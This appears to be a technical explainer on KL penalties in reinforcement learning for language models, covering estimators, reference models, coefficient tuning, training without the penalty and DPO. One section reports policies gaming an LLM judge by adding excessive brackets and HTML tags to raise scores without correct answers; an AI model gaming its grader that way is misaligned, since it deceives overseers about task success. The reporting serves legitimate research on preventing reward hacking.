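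*On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, ICLR 2026) identifies this mismatch in GRPO and derives the weight that each form of KL needs. It also shows that k3 corresponds exactly to the unnormalized KL, which is the usual KL plus the difference in total probability between the two distributions. That difference is zero when both distributions sum to 1. The paper's corrected algorithm scored up to 6 percentage points higher on the AIME mathematics competitions than DAPO, a recipe that drops the KL term. The algorithm also limits extreme weights and updates the reference during training, so the gain can't be credited to the KL correction alone.

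Weighting each token separately corrects for the choice of that token, but not for the text before it, which the older policy also wrote. Amini and colleagues give an unbiased formula that weights by the probability ratio of the whole response. That ratio is the product of the token ratios, so it can become extreme over a long response.

Shah and colleagues tested uncorrected penalties in a heavily off-policy setting, with β = 0.005. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on MATH and a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on Countdown, a number puzzle. None of the four combinations of estimator and placement has an unbiased gradient in this setting. Even so, k1 in the reward and k3 in the loss stabilized training that was unstable without a penalty, while the other two combinations did not. In evaluations of the MATH-trained model, k1 in the reward again scored higher than k3 in the loss.

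### Using more of the vocabulary

At each position, the sampled estimators use only the probability that each model gives the sampled token. Amini and colleagues instead calculate the exact KL over the whole vocabulary at each position of a sampled response and add up the results, a technique called Rao–Blackwellization. The estimate is unbiased and can't be negative, and its variance is never higher than k1's. In the film-review test, it reduced the standard deviation from 0.16 to 0.11. They also trained 18 models with each estimator. Of the models with the best reward for their KL, 76% were trained with the full-vocabulary version.

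The full-vocabulary KL takes little extra computation. *Fluent Alignment with Disfluent Judges* (Samuel, Øvrelid and colleagues, 2025) used it to train an 11-billion-parameter Norwegian model and called the overhead negligible. Memory is the bigger problem. For 256 responses of 1,000 tokens and a vocabulary of 150,000, one model's probabilities take up about 77 gigabytes at two bytes each, if stored all at once. A sampled estimator needs only 256,000 numbers per model. *Decoupling KL and Trajectories* (2026) describes how to compute the exact KL without this storage, by processing the vocabulary in blocks and keeping only running totals.

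Another option is to sum the KL exactly over the k most probable tokens and estimate the rest from one sampled token, as Zhang and Ba do. With a correction term, both the value and the gradient are unbiased for any k. In their search experiments, replacing k3 with a top-k forward KL raised average accuracy from 34.8% to 42.3%. Because k3 in the loss already follows a forward-KL gradient, most of that gain presumably came from reducing noise. A top-k reverse KL reached only 36.4%, or 42.5% with an added term that encourages entropy. At k = 32, leaving out the sampled token barely changed the average, which was 42.2%.

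*Efficient KL Divergence Estimation via Truncated Top-K Integration for Large Language Models* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) combines a top-k sum with importance weights and reports values close to the full-vocabulary estimate. One can also merge the tokens outside the top k into a single category. *Contrastive Reinforced Policy Optimization via Privileged Self-Distillation* (2026) proves that merging them this way never overstates the KL, and reports that the merged tokens held at most 1% of the probability with k = 100.

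Discarding the tokens outside the top k and rescaling the ones kept is riskier because it changes the objective. In interpretability research on GPT-2 Small, *Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale* (2026) reports that training on the top 256 tokens cut peak memory from 16.3 to 4.7 gigabytes but raised the final KL from 0.043 to 0.054. A partial sum also doesn't always save time. In a test for faster text generation, *JuDi* (2026) found the full-vocabulary calculation 1.8 times as fast as the fastest top-k version, because selecting the top tokens requires irregular memory access.

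### PPO's limit on each update

PPO's update limit compares the current policy with the recent one that produced the samples, while the reference penalty compares it with the reference model. Once an update has changed a token's probability by more than a set fraction, commonly 20%, in the direction that training favors, PPO removes the incentive to change it further.

This limit resets with each batch. A token whose probability rises by 20% in each of 20 batches ends up 38 times as probable, a log ratio of 3.6 nats, without exceeding the limit.

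The PPO variant that limits updates with a KL penalty doubles or halves the penalty's coefficient to keep each update near a target size (RLHF Book, *Lecture 10*). Zhang (2026), in *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization*, also measures KL from the policy that generated the data and needs no separate reference model.

### Checking a KL curve that looks wrong

Negative values are normal for k1 on single tokens and can occur in small batches. An average that stays negative over many batches suggests that the samples didn't come from the policy whose probabilities are in the formula. The samples may be out of date, or the system may have sampled at a different temperature. Zhang notes that the generation and training software can also assign different probabilities with identical weights, because their numerical precision and sampling settings differ. The most direct check is to score the same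 tokens with both programs. If the reference is the starting model, the KL should also be zero before the first update.

Switching to k3 would hide this fault, because k3 can't be negative. According to PyTorch's documentation page *k3_kl_token_estimate*, k3 computed on tokens from any other source is still nonnegative but no longer estimates either the forward or the reverse KL.

A sudden jump in the KL estimate may come from a single token. If the policy gives a sampled token 0.1% and the reference gives it 50%, k3 is about 493 and k1 is −6.2. In a response of 1,000 tokens, that token adds 0.49 to the average of k3 and subtracts 0.006 from the average of k1. Plotting both averages and the largest single-token value helps diagnose a jump, as does computing the full-vocabulary KL on a few saved responses. If the full-vocabulary KL hasn't jumped, the policy probably hasn't changed suddenly.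 A sudden fall to zero usually means that someone has replaced the reference with the current policy.

Response length also affects the KL curve. At 0.02 nats per token, a response of 100 tokens has a KL of 2 nats and one of 1,000 tokens has 20. If responses grow longer during training, the KL per response can rise while the KL per token stays flat, so the plot should show both. If the code averages over tokens instead of summing, the penalty on a 1,000-token response is 1,000 times smaller for the same β. Both KL figures should include only tokens that the policy generated, because padding and text returned by a search engine or other tool would distort them.

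## Choosing the reference model, the coefficient and its schedule

A developer who can estimate the KL reliably still has to decide which model to measure it from and how much reward to deduct per nat. Theory narrows these choices but doesn't settle them, so most published settings come from trial and error.

### Which model to use as the reference

The reference is usually the model that reinforcement learning starts from, so the penalty acts only on what reinforcement learning changes. If the reference is an earlier model, such as the pretrained model, the KL is positive from the start, and the penalty also pushes the policy to undo the fine-tuning done before reinforcement learning.

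Ouyang and colleagues tried the pretrained model as the reference because InstructGPT's scores had fallen on some standard language benchmarks. Using a version with 1.3 billion parameters, they removed the separate term for pretraining text from the objective and raised β as far as 2, 100 times their default. The benchmark declines remained, and the reward fell significantly. A developer can also change the reference by changing the SFT stage that produces it. Ouyang and colleagues mixed 10% pretraining data into that stage because they found it helped the later PPO training.

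Sampling temperature changes the reference too. Ziegler and colleagues used a temperature of 0.7 for the style tasks and Reddit summaries, and 0.5 for news summaries. A temperature of 0.5 squares each token's probability and rescales the results to sum to 1, so if the only two possible tokens have probabilities of 90% and 10%, these become 98.8% and 1.2%. Choosing the rarer token then adds about 2.1 nats more to the log ratio than at a temperature of 1.

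The reference can also change during training. Some developers periodically replace it with the current policy. *Enhancing Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning with an Online Refiner* (2026) instead has the reference model make minimal corrections to the policy's outputs. The constraint tightens when the outputs get worse and loosens when they improve. In dialogue and code generation, policies trained this way reached substantially higher rewards and remained stable even far from the reference.

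### Why a coefficient means little on its own

The effect of β depends on how much the reward varies. For a Gaussian reward with standard deviation σ among the reference's responses to a prompt, the optimal policy's KL is

KL = ½ · (σ/β)²

At β = 0.1, this is 12.5 nats if σ is 0.5, 50 nats if σ is 1, and 200 nats if σ is 2. Real runs may end well below the larger figures, which hold only if training reaches the optimum and the reward stays Gaussian far into its tail.

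Normalizing the reward to a variance of 1, as Ziegler and colleagues did, makes coefficients easier to compare. But that variance includes differences between prompts, and only differences between responses to the same prompt affect the optimal policy. If half the variance came from the prompts, the optimal policy at β = 0.1 would have a KL divergence of 25 nats from the reference model instead of 50.

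Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, did not normalize their rewards. They found PPO quite robust to this, even though their reward models could have very different output ranges. Their code rescaled the advantages, which measure how much better an action turned out than expected. This helps keep updates a similar size, but it doesn't change the balance between the reward and the penalty because it rescales both together. The result suggests that reward scale matters less in a short run than at the optimum.

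GRPO divides each reward by the standard deviation of the rewards within its group of responses, so multiplying every reward by 10 changes nothing. However, the strength of the KL penalty relative to the reward then varies by prompt. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. The standard deviation is 0.5 if 8 of 16 responses are correct and 0.24 if only one is, so the same β is about half as strong on the harder prompt.

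Sometimes the scale of the reward can't be known in advance. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation* (2026) uses the change that reinforcement learning made to a teacher model as the reward for a student. The size of this reward depends on the reward and KL coefficient used to train the teacher, which can't be determined from its weights. The method therefore adjusts the student's KL coefficient during training.

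Response length matters because a reward model gives one score per response, while the sequence-level penalty adds up over tokens. At 0.1 nats per token and β = 0.1, the penalty subtracts 0.24 from the reward for a 24-token continuation and 10 from the reward for a 1,000-token answer. The effect of a KL target also depends on length, since six nats is 0.25 nats per token over 24 tokens but 0.006 over 1,000.

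### A fixed coefficient or a KL target

A developer can fix β and accept whatever KL results, or choose a target KL and adjust β to reach it. Ziegler and colleagues used a target in some experiments because the spread of final KLs among runs with the same β made them hard to compare. Their controller updates β in two steps:

e = (KL − target) / target, limited to between −0.2 and 0.2

new β = β · (1 + 0.1·e)

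Suppose the target is 6 nats and the policy is at 9. The relative error is (9 − 6)/6 = 0.5, which the controller clips to 0.2, so β rises by 2%. At 6.6 nats, the error is 0.1 and β rises by 1%. Since no step can change β by more than 2%, doubling it takes at least 35 steps. The style tasks had targets of 6 nats for descriptive continuations and 10 for positive ones. They had about 1,950 batches, so adjusting β after each batch would have left plenty of time for it to adapt.

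This controller can overshoot. At the start of a run, the KL is near zero, so β falls by 2% per step. After 100 steps, β is 87% lower, which may be too low to hold the KL at the target once it gets there. *Pixelis* (2026) adds terms for the accumulated error and its rate of change, as industrial controllers do, and uses a smoothed KL. Its target is 0.15 nats per token, with an allowed range of 0.10 to 0.20. The paper reports faster settling and less overshoot than with purely proportional updates.

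A KL target makes runs easier to compare, but it also pushes the policy to move that far from the reference even when doing so gains little reward, because the controller keeps lowering β while the KL is below the target. With a fixed β, the policy moves further only if the extra reward exceeds the added penalty. Ivison and colleagues used a fixed coefficient and observed that most recent PPO implementations did too. Of the four other open implementations they compared, only one had an adaptive controller.

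### How the KL budget should grow with preference data

A reward model trained on more comparisons should stay accurate further from the reference. The limit that Aouad and colleagues derived for independent Gaussian rewards suggests how much further. With M comparisons and a KL budget of K, the attainable gain grows roughly as

√( min( log M, K ) )

The best of N independent Gaussian draws is on average about √(2·log N) standard deviations above the mean when N is large, and a policy that always chooses it has a KL divergence of about log N nats from the reference model. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, so once a policy has concentrated on the best of those, increasing the KL divergence further brings no gain. The KL budget should therefore grow with log M. With a smaller budget, the policy misses reward it could have gained, and a larger one risks overoptimization.

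The model also assumes that nobody uses knowledge of the rewards or of future prompts to choose which pairs to compare. Labels may be perfect or follow the Bradley–Terry formula. A proven upper limit holds for every such dataset, and a dataset that compares every pair within a set of about √(2M) responses comes close to it. Doubling M adds about 0.69 nats to the useful budget under the upper limit and about 0.35 under this construction.

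Either way, more data helps little. If every response is relevant to every prompt, the upper limit on the gain is 3.77 standard deviations with 600 comparisons and 5.16 with 300,000. Doubling the data to 600,000 comparisons raises the limit by only 2.6%, to 5.29.

To test the law, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold reward and trained proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on its preferences. They varied M from 600 to 300,000 and recorded the highest gold reward that best-of-n reached on 128 new prompts. They also repeated the test by reweighting the sampled responses by their proxy reward. For the smallest proxy with perfect labels and best-of-n, four formulas with two free parameters each fitted the results as follows:

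| Gain grows in proportion to | Share of variance explained |
|---|---|
| √(log M) | 99.2% |
| log M | 99.0% |
| √M | 80.3% |
| M | 57.1% |

The experiment clearly rules out growth as fast as √M but barely distinguishes √(log M) from log M. With noisy labels, log M fitted slightly better for the smallest proxy, and √(log M) fitted slightly better for the larger ones.

The evidence for the budget rule is also indirect. The fits predict the height of the peak in gold reward, not the KL at which it occurs. None of the test responses had appeared in a comparison. Taken literally, the theory predicts no gain on such responses, so any gain must come from the reward model generalizing. The researchers also selected from fixed samples instead of training policies. The rule is therefore more useful for adjusting a budget that already works than for setting one from scratch. A team whose best results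 came at 10 nats with 50,000 comparisons might try 10.7 to 11.4 nats with 200,000.

Experiments can also help find a limit. *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) describes fine-tuning several safety-trained models on grade-school mathematics at mild to aggressive settings. Helpfulness nearly collapsed in all of them at a KL divergence of about 0.3 nats per token from the model before fine-tuning, so the researchers adopted that figure as their main budget.

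### Starting values and sweeps

Ouyang and colleagues compared labelers' quality ratings of InstructGPT models trained with different KL coefficients. Ratings were best at about 0.01 to 0.02 and poor at both 0 and 2. Ratings were poor at 0 even though the training objective included the separate term for pretraining text, so that term did not make the KL penalty unnecessary.

The best β also depends on the reward model. Ivison and colleagues trained a 13-billion-parameter policy with reward models of 13 and 70 billion parameters, testing β from 0.01 to 0.05. With the smaller reward model, average performance across their benchmarks dropped sharply as β fell. With the larger one, performance was less sensitive to β and peaked at a lower value. They settled on 0.05 for the smaller reward models and 0.0325 for the larger ones. This pattern fits earlier evidence that larger reward models are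 harder to overoptimize.

Their sweep also shows how an evaluation can favor a low β. On AlpacaEval 2, which GPT-4 judges, the win rate was highest at the lowest β shown, while accuracy on grade-school mathematics fell. The reward models had also learned from GPT-4's preferences, so a lower β brought the policy closer to what the judge preferred. Developers therefore need a measure that doesn't share the reward model's errors.

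Newer sweeps disagree about the best value, partly because they use different algorithms and tasks:

- *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) covers online DPO, which collects new preference pairs from the policy as it trains. Lowering β from 0.1 to 0.002 raised the peak gold rating from 357 to 1,122 on an Elo scale, like the one used in chess. Since 0.002 was the lowest value tested, the best one may be lower still.
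- *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) reports the best final results at 0.03, the middle of three values. Larger values held the policy back, and smaller ones could make the gains less stable.
- *Learning When to Plan* (2025) reports a PPO sweep with an 8-billion-parameter agent in Crafter, a survival game. Performance was best at 0.1 and similar up to 0.2. At 0.05, the agent tended to plan only once, at the beginning, and at 0.3 it often attempted invalid actions.
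- *Few-Shot Vision-Language Reasoning for Satellite Imagery via Verifiable Rewards* (2025) compares 0.001 with 0.04, GRPO's original default. The lower value scored 2.4 percentage points higher on image classification and 2.2 higher on visual questions. With β = 0.04, the model wrote long, often nonsensical responses for about 200 steps.

The satellite result is surprising, since a stronger pull toward the reference should discourage nonsense. GRPO's KL estimator, k3, may be the cause, because it can produce very large updates when placed in the loss. When answers are checked automatically, some runs do best without a penalty. In *AGPO* (2026), a coefficient of 0 scored slightly better overall than 0.0005 or 0.001.

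The following table lists coefficients for methods that optimize a reward directly:

| Source | Task and algorithm | Details of the setting | β chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ziegler and colleagues | News summaries, PPO | Reward variance of 1, up to 75 tokens | 0.1 |
| Ziegler and colleagues | Reddit summaries, PPO | Reward variance of 1, up to 75 tokens | 0.03 |
| Ouyang and colleagues | Following instructions, PPO | 6-billion-parameter reward model, up to 1,000 tokens | 0.02 |
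| Bai and colleagues | Helpful and harmless assistant, PPO | KL usually below 100 nats | 0.001 |
| Ivison and colleagues | General assistant, PPO | 13-billion-parameter reward model, up to 1,024 tokens | 0.05 |
| Ivison and colleagues | General assistant, PPO | 70-billion-parameter reward model, up to 1,024 tokens | 0.0325 |
| *Learning When to Plan* | Survival game, PPO | Reward from the game | 0.1 |
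| *Few-Shot Vision-Language Reasoning for Satellite Imagery via Verifiable Rewards* | Satellite images, GRPO | Automatically checked answers | 0.001 |

A sensible starting point is a β value from a run with the same algorithm and similar response lengths, rescaled to the new reward. If the rewards' standard deviation σ was 1 in that run and is 3 in the new one, a β of 0.05 becomes 0.15 under PPO. Because the ratio of σ to β matters, a sweep should multiply β by a constant factor at each step. It should also record the KL each run reaches and, if possible, repeat runs with different seeds.

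### Changing the coefficient over time

A coefficient can also follow a schedule set in advance. *KDRL* (2025) tests lowering β by a constant amount at each step until it reaches a minimum. This schedule performed better overall than the constant coefficients. With a constant β of 0.005, responses quickly got longer and received less reward, probably because more of them hit the length limit. But *KDRL* measures KL from a stronger teacher model, so a high β early in training helps the policy learn from the teacher. A penalty toward the policy's own starting point doesn't have that benefit.

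In theory, a β schedule affects only the path to the optimum when the penalty is the ordinary one. If training continues long enough at the final β, the policy approaches the same optimum as it would with that β throughout. A high β early in training may keep it stable, but it can't prevent reward hacking that the final β allows.

### Penalties that vary by token

A uniform penalty charges the same amount per nat at every position, even though the reference may be a better guide at some positions than at others. Vassoyan, Beau and Plaud (2025), in *Ignore the KL Penalty!*, reduce the penalty where the reference is uncertain. They multiply each token's log ratio by

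( (H_max − H) / H_max )^b

where H is the entropy of the reference's next-token distribution, H_max is the highest entropy possible, and b controls how strongly uncertainty matters. The weight is 1 if the reference is certain of the next token and 0 if it considers every token equally likely.

To test this, they first trained an 85-million-parameter model with the GPT-2 architecture to add numbers of up to seven digits, writing out each step. They then used reinforcement learning to teach it eight-digit sums, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. Most mistakes came from a few "critical tokens", where the model tended to treat a number as if it were shorter. The pretrained model was less certain about these tokens than about the rest.

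The weighted penalty gave significantly higher accuracy than the standard one. With the standard penalty, the probability of the right choice at critical tokens often fell back to its initial level, whereas with the weighted penalty it rose and stayed high. The advantage held over a wide range of values of b. However, the experiment used a small model and a task where the reference model happened to be uncertain where it was wrong. If a reference model is confidently wrong, the weight stays close to 1 and the penalty still discourages correcting the error.

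The exponent b also needs adjusting for vocabulary size. With 20 possible characters, a reference model that splits its probability evenly between two of them gets a weight of 0.77 at b = 1 and 0.07 at b = 10. With GPT-2's usual 50,257 tokens, the same split gives 0.94 and 0.52.

Later methods use the entropy of the policy being trained. In *Stabilizing Knowledge, Promoting Reasoning*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) remove the penalty from the 20% of tokens with the highest entropy in each response, which they associate with reasoning steps. They give the other tokens, which they associate with factual knowledge and word endings, a coefficient of 0.001. On a programming benchmark, this setting scored 29.4%, compared with 26.6% for a coefficient of 0 and 26.2% for 0.005. Without the penalty, entropy dropped quickly and the model repeated itself more.

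That sweep supports penalizing low-entropy tokens, but it doesn't show that a selective penalty is better than a uniform one, because no run used a uniform penalty. In the main experiments, a 30-billion-parameter model averaged 74.6% on mathematics with the new method and 68.8% with GRPO. The GRPO runs had no KL penalty, and the new method also allowed larger updates on high-entropy tokens, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from the KL weights.

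Other papers vary the weights differently. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Semantic and Token Entropy for LLM Reasoning* (2025) also penalizes low-entropy tokens, but adjusts each token's penalty according to how much the token is likely to reduce the policy's entropy. *MGE-PO* (2026) lowers the weight gradually as entropy rises, from 1.2 for a token with zero entropy to 1 at average entropy and 0.8 at twice the average. *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026) removes the penalty only for redundant tokens in responses that exceed a length limit, so that the pull toward the reference doesn't preserve unnecessary text.

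With any of these weightings, the penalty no longer equals a single β times the KL, so the simple formula for the optimal policy doesn't apply. Two runs with the same total penalty can also end at different distances from the reference, so it's important to record the unweighted KL as well.

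## Training without the penalty when answers can be checked

Entropy weighting removes the KL penalty at some tokens, and many developers of reasoning models remove it at all tokens by setting β to zero. These models write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. Developers train them largely on mathematics, science and coding problems, where a program can check the result. Researchers call this kind of training reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

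*DAPO* (2025), from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, dropped the KL penalty from a modified version of GRPO, and *Open-Reasoner-Zero* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) dropped it from PPO. The reports on two larger open models, *GLM-4.5* (2025) and *Olmo 3* (2025), also describe training without the penalty. So do *UloRL* (2025), which covers very long outputs, and two smaller projects, *Aryabhata 2* (2026) and *Learning When to Think* (2026).

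Some reasoning models and recent papers still use the penalty, however. DeepSeek-R1 used it, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) reproduces the objective. Hu and colleagues also list Kimi k1.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, as a reasoning model trained with a KL term. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) reports that Kimi K2, the successor to k1.5, kept the term for stability. *Crossing the Reward Bridge* (2025) and *CatalyticMLLM* (2026), which is about a model for catalytic materials, keep it for other reasons. *More Powerful, Less Verifiable?* (November 2026) used it in both PPO and GRPO runs.

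| Source | Penalty | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| *DAPO* | None | Reasoning models move far from the initial model |
| Hu and colleagues | None | Better scores, faster training, less tuning |
| *GLM-4.5*, reasoning stage | None | None stated |
| *Olmo 3* | None | Common practice; freer updates without overoptimization or instability |
| *UloRL* | None | Follows *DAPO* |
| *Aryabhata 2* | None | Not enough GPU memory |
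| *Learning When to Think* | None | Room to explore new behavior |
| Kimi K2 | Kept | Training stability |
| *Crossing the Reward Bridge* | β = 0.01 | Bias in a learned reward model |
| *CatalyticMLLM* | Kept | Prevents degraded language, format drift and exploitative outputs |

### The case for dropping it

Unlike a learned reward model, a program that compares a final answer with the correct one applies the same rule however far the policy has moved from the reference model. Developers then need to choose problems that the program can grade reliably. *DAPO* rewrote questions so that every answer was an integer, for example by asking for a + b + c when the original answer was (a + √b)/c. Hu and colleagues left out problems that their rule couldn't easily grade, such as multiple-choice questions and proofs.

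A program that checks answers usually ignores everything before the final answer. With β at zero, any two policies that always answer correctly score the same, even if one writes unreadable reasoning. A small positive β would favor the policy closer to the reference. *GLM-4.5* describes a more direct remedy for language mixing, excessive repetition and formatting mistakes. Because these faults often appear in less than 1% of outputs, the developers collected prompts likely to trigger them and penalized the faults in a separate training stage.

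*DAPO* justifies the removal by distance. A model that learns long reasoning can diverge significantly from its starting point, so the restriction is unnecessary. Taken literally, this shows only that the penalty would be large. Correct answers can in principle be close to the reference. Suppose a check gives 1 for a correct response and 0 for a wrong one, and the reference solves a problem with probability p. The optimal policy multiplies the odds of a correct response by exp(1/β). As β approaches zero, this policy becomes the reference conditioned on being correct, with

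KL = log(1/p)

That is 0.7 nats if the reference solves the problem half the time and 6.9 nats if it succeeds once in a thousand attempts. At β = 0.01, even 6.9 nats would reduce the 1-point reward for a correct answer by only 0.07.

Real training is less selective, because the policy must choose each token before the rest of the solution is written. It learns general habits, such as rechecking its steps, which change its probabilities throughout a response. If β is 0.01 and the policy diverges from the reference model by an average of 0.02 nats per token, a KL penalty in the reward would deduct 2 points from a 10,000-token response, twice the reward for a correct answer. GRPO avoids this large deduction by averaging the penalty over tokens, but the penalty still discourages the new habits.

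The same argument applies to models that learn to reason less. In *Learning When to Think*, the policy has to discover when to answer quickly or stop reasoning early. Its starting model rarely does either, so the researchers expected a KL penalty toward that model to hinder learning.

Dropping the penalty also removes the need to keep the reference model in memory. At two bytes per weight, a 32-billion-parameter reference takes up 64 gigabytes, most of the 80 gigabytes on a typical H100 GPU. *Aryabhata 2* reports that the policy and reference together didn't fit on the two H100s available. The time saved is usually smaller, since the reference can score all the tokens of a finished response in parallel, while the policy generates them one by one.

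Some teams can keep the penalty without holding a second copy of the model in memory. *More Powerful, Less Verifiable?* uses low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original model frozen. If the reference is the starting model, switching off the added weights recovers it.

### What the removal contributes

These recipes show that training can succeed without the penalty, but few test how much removing it helps. *DAPO* reports that scores on the 2024 AIME mathematics competition rose from 30% with basic GRPO to 50%. It attributes the gain to five other changes, added one at a time, and does not separately test removing the KL term.

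Hu and colleagues compared training a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with a KL term in the loss, in the reward, and in neither. The runs with neither had the highest average score on two mathematics tests and a set of graduate-level science questions, and their responses also grew longer. Training a Llama model on different data also worked best without a KL loss. The researchers concluded that both forms of the penalty slow training, so part of the difference may be due to slower progress rather than a lower final score.

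Similarly, *A Comedy of Estimators* reports that accuracy on competition mathematics rose as β fell from 1 to 0.05 when the training samples came from the current policy. This happened both with k1 in the reward and with k3 in the loss. But even 0.05 is five times the coefficient in *Crossing the Reward Bridge*, so this sweep provides little evidence about whether a very small penalty does any harm.

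### The same problems with a rule and with a judge

Ackermann and colleagues changed the grader while keeping the problems the same. They trained Qwen2.5 chat models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters on GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems. In some runs, a rule checked the answer. In others, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model acted as the judge and scored correctness from 1 to 5. The judge could see the correct answer. The researchers also tested gradient regularization, their proposed replacement for the KL penalty, which steers training away from places where a small change to the weights would change the reward sharply. Accuracy on the test problems was as follows:

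| Grader | Policy size | Before training | No penalty | KL penalty | Gradient regularization |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule | 0.5 billion | 3.0% | 52.1% | 44.2% | 56.2% |
| Rule | 1.5 billion | 37.5% | 72.9% | 72.4% | 75.7% |
| Judge | 0.5 billion | 3.0% | 20.7% | 24.2% | 41.0% |
| Judge | 1.5 billion | 37.5% | 1.9% | 55.5% | 67.8% |

When the rule scored answers, the KL penalty lowered the smaller model's accuracy by 7.9 percentage points and the larger model's by only 0.5. When the judge scored them, the larger model reached 55.5% with the penalty but fell to 1.9% without it, far below its accuracy before training. The researchers saw models trained without the penalty add excessive brackets and new HTML tags, which raised the judge's scores without making the answers right, even though the judge had been given the correct answer.

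The smaller model's results are averages over three runs. The gap with the rule is much larger than the variation between runs, but the 3.5-point gain with the judge is not. The larger model's results come from single runs. A 54-point difference is unlikely to be due to chance, although its size may depend on when in training the model starts using the trick.

The penalty's effect on accuracy is also specific to this setup. The researchers took β = 0.05 from their RLHF experiments and didn't tune it for mathematics. A correct answer earned 2 points. By the formula above, a model that always solved a problem the reference solves once in a thousand attempts would incur a penalty of only about 0.35 points. The optimal policy under the penalty could therefore be much more accurate than 44.2%, so the penalty probably lowered accuracy by slowing or distorting training. The smaller model may have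 lost more because it started at 3.0% and had more to learn.

The experiment suggests that the penalty is worth its drawbacks when the policy can easily reach responses that fool the grader. This can be true even when the reward is called "verifiable", because the verifier may itself be a learned model. *Crossing the Reward Bridge* uses a 7-billion-parameter verifier fine-tuned on 160,000 examples from a larger model, and keeps the penalty to reduce the effects of the verifier's bias.

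Another option is to use a better judge. In further runs by Ackermann and colleagues, the 0.5-billion-parameter policy did about as well when trained with a 4-billion-parameter judge and no regularization as it did with the original judge and gradient regularization.

Rules can also reward the wrong thing. In the GSM8K runs, formatting was worth up to 3 points and a correct answer 2, and without regularization the smaller model focused too much on formatting. The problem was subtler on MATH. Between steps 250 and 1,000 of an unregularized run, accuracy rose from 87.0% to 87.9% on the problem types that were easiest for the starting model, but fell from 15.2% to 14.3% on the hardest. With gradient regularization, accuracy on the hardest types rose from 15.4% to 16.2%. The researchers didn't try a KL penalty on MATH, so it's unclear whether one would have helped.

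### The case for keeping it: stability

Training can be unstable even when the reward is exact. The strongest evidence for keeping a small penalty comes from *A Comedy of Estimators*, where a small, suitably placed penalty stabilized heavily off-policy (asynchronous) runs in which responses could be about ten updates old. The paper also reports that regularly resetting the reference model can close the performance gap between penalized and unpenalized training.

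Long runs don't necessarily need a penalty. The asynchronous runs lasted at most 350 steps, while Hu and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter model for 1,200 steps without a penalty. They updated the policy only once on each batch, so their samples were always current. But old samples aren't always a problem, since the *DAPO* recipe makes 16 updates from each batch.

Recipes without the penalty often have other safeguards. *DAPO* and *Olmo 3* keep PPO's limit on each update, and *Olmo 3* adds a capped importance weight to correct for differences between the generation and training software. Developers may also need another way to preserve variety. *DAPO* reports that in early runs with basic PPO or GRPO, the policy's entropy fell quickly and the responses within some groups became nearly identical. Under the usual 20% limit, the training objective gives no incentive to raise a token's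 probability from 1% to above 1.2% in one round of updates. Raising the upper limit to 28% allowed larger increases for rare tokens and kept entropy higher.

*Target Policy Optimization* (2026) reports that GRPO collapsed without a KL term when the reward came only at the end of a sequence. The models were trained from scratch with no reference model, and the KL term measured distance from the policy that had generated the samples. The result therefore supports limiting how far the policy moves in each round of updates, not keeping it close to the starting model.

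A reference model can help even without a KL term. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026) proposes a loss that makes incorrect responses less probable. Its effect is strong while the policy gives an incorrect response at least as much probability as the reference does. The effect fades once the probability falls below that level, so training doesn't keep strongly suppressing mistakes that the policy has already mostly stopped making.

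A recipe can also include a penalty that has no stabilizing effect. The formula in *CatalyticMLLM* puts k1 in the loss, where it doesn't pull the policy toward the reference. If the code follows that formula, the penalty only subtracts β from every response's advantage.

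## How far direct preference optimization moves from its reference

Direct preference optimization (DPO) pulls the policy toward the reference through the form of its loss, which has no KL penalty term. Rafailov and colleagues derived this loss from the formula for the optimal policy under a KL penalty. If the Bradley–Terry model holds and the data covers every response, the policy that minimizes the DPO loss is also the optimum of penalized reinforcement learning. With a real dataset, a DPO policy can end up far from the reference at an ordinary β, and in some runs it barely moves even when β is very small.

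### Deriving the loss

The optimal policy multiplies each response's reference probability by exp(r/β) and divides by Z. Solving that formula for the reward gives

r(x,y) = β·log( π*(y|x) / ρ(y|x) ) + β·log Z(x)

The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so Z cancels. For a preferred response y_w and a rejected response y_l, let

Δ = log( π(y_w|x) / ρ(y_w|x) ) − log( π(y_l|x) / ρ(y_l|x) )

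This margin measures, in nats, how much training has raised the preferred response relative to the rejected one. The predicted chance that a person prefers y_w is σ(βΔ), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)). Making the labels in the dataset as probable as possible means minimizing the average of

L = −log σ(βΔ)

DPO therefore fits a reward model in which a response's "implicit reward" is β times its log ratio. Rafailov and colleagues prove that this form can represent any reward consistent with the Bradley–Terry model, apart from a constant for each prompt, which has no effect.

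The gradient of the loss is

−β · σ(−βΔ) · ( ∇log π(y_w|x) − ∇log π(y_l|x) )

Each update pushes the probability of the preferred response up and that of the rejected one down. The weight σ(−βΔ) is largest for pairs where the implicit reward is higher for the rejected response. When Rafailov and colleagues left out this weighting, the model could degenerate.

PPO samples responses from the policy and penalizes their log ratios. DPO takes no samples, and its loss depends on the policy only through Δ for the pairs in the dataset. Suppose the reference gives responses A and B almost 50% each and a third response, C, one in a million. The dataset has a single label, which prefers A to B. Here are two policies that DPO can't tell apart:

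| Policy | A | B | C | Δ (nats) | Loss at β = 0.1 | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modest change | 75% | 25% | 0.0001% | 1.10 | 0.64 | 0.13 |
| Collapse onto C | 0.3% | 0.1% | 99.6% | 1.10 | 0.64 | 13.7 |

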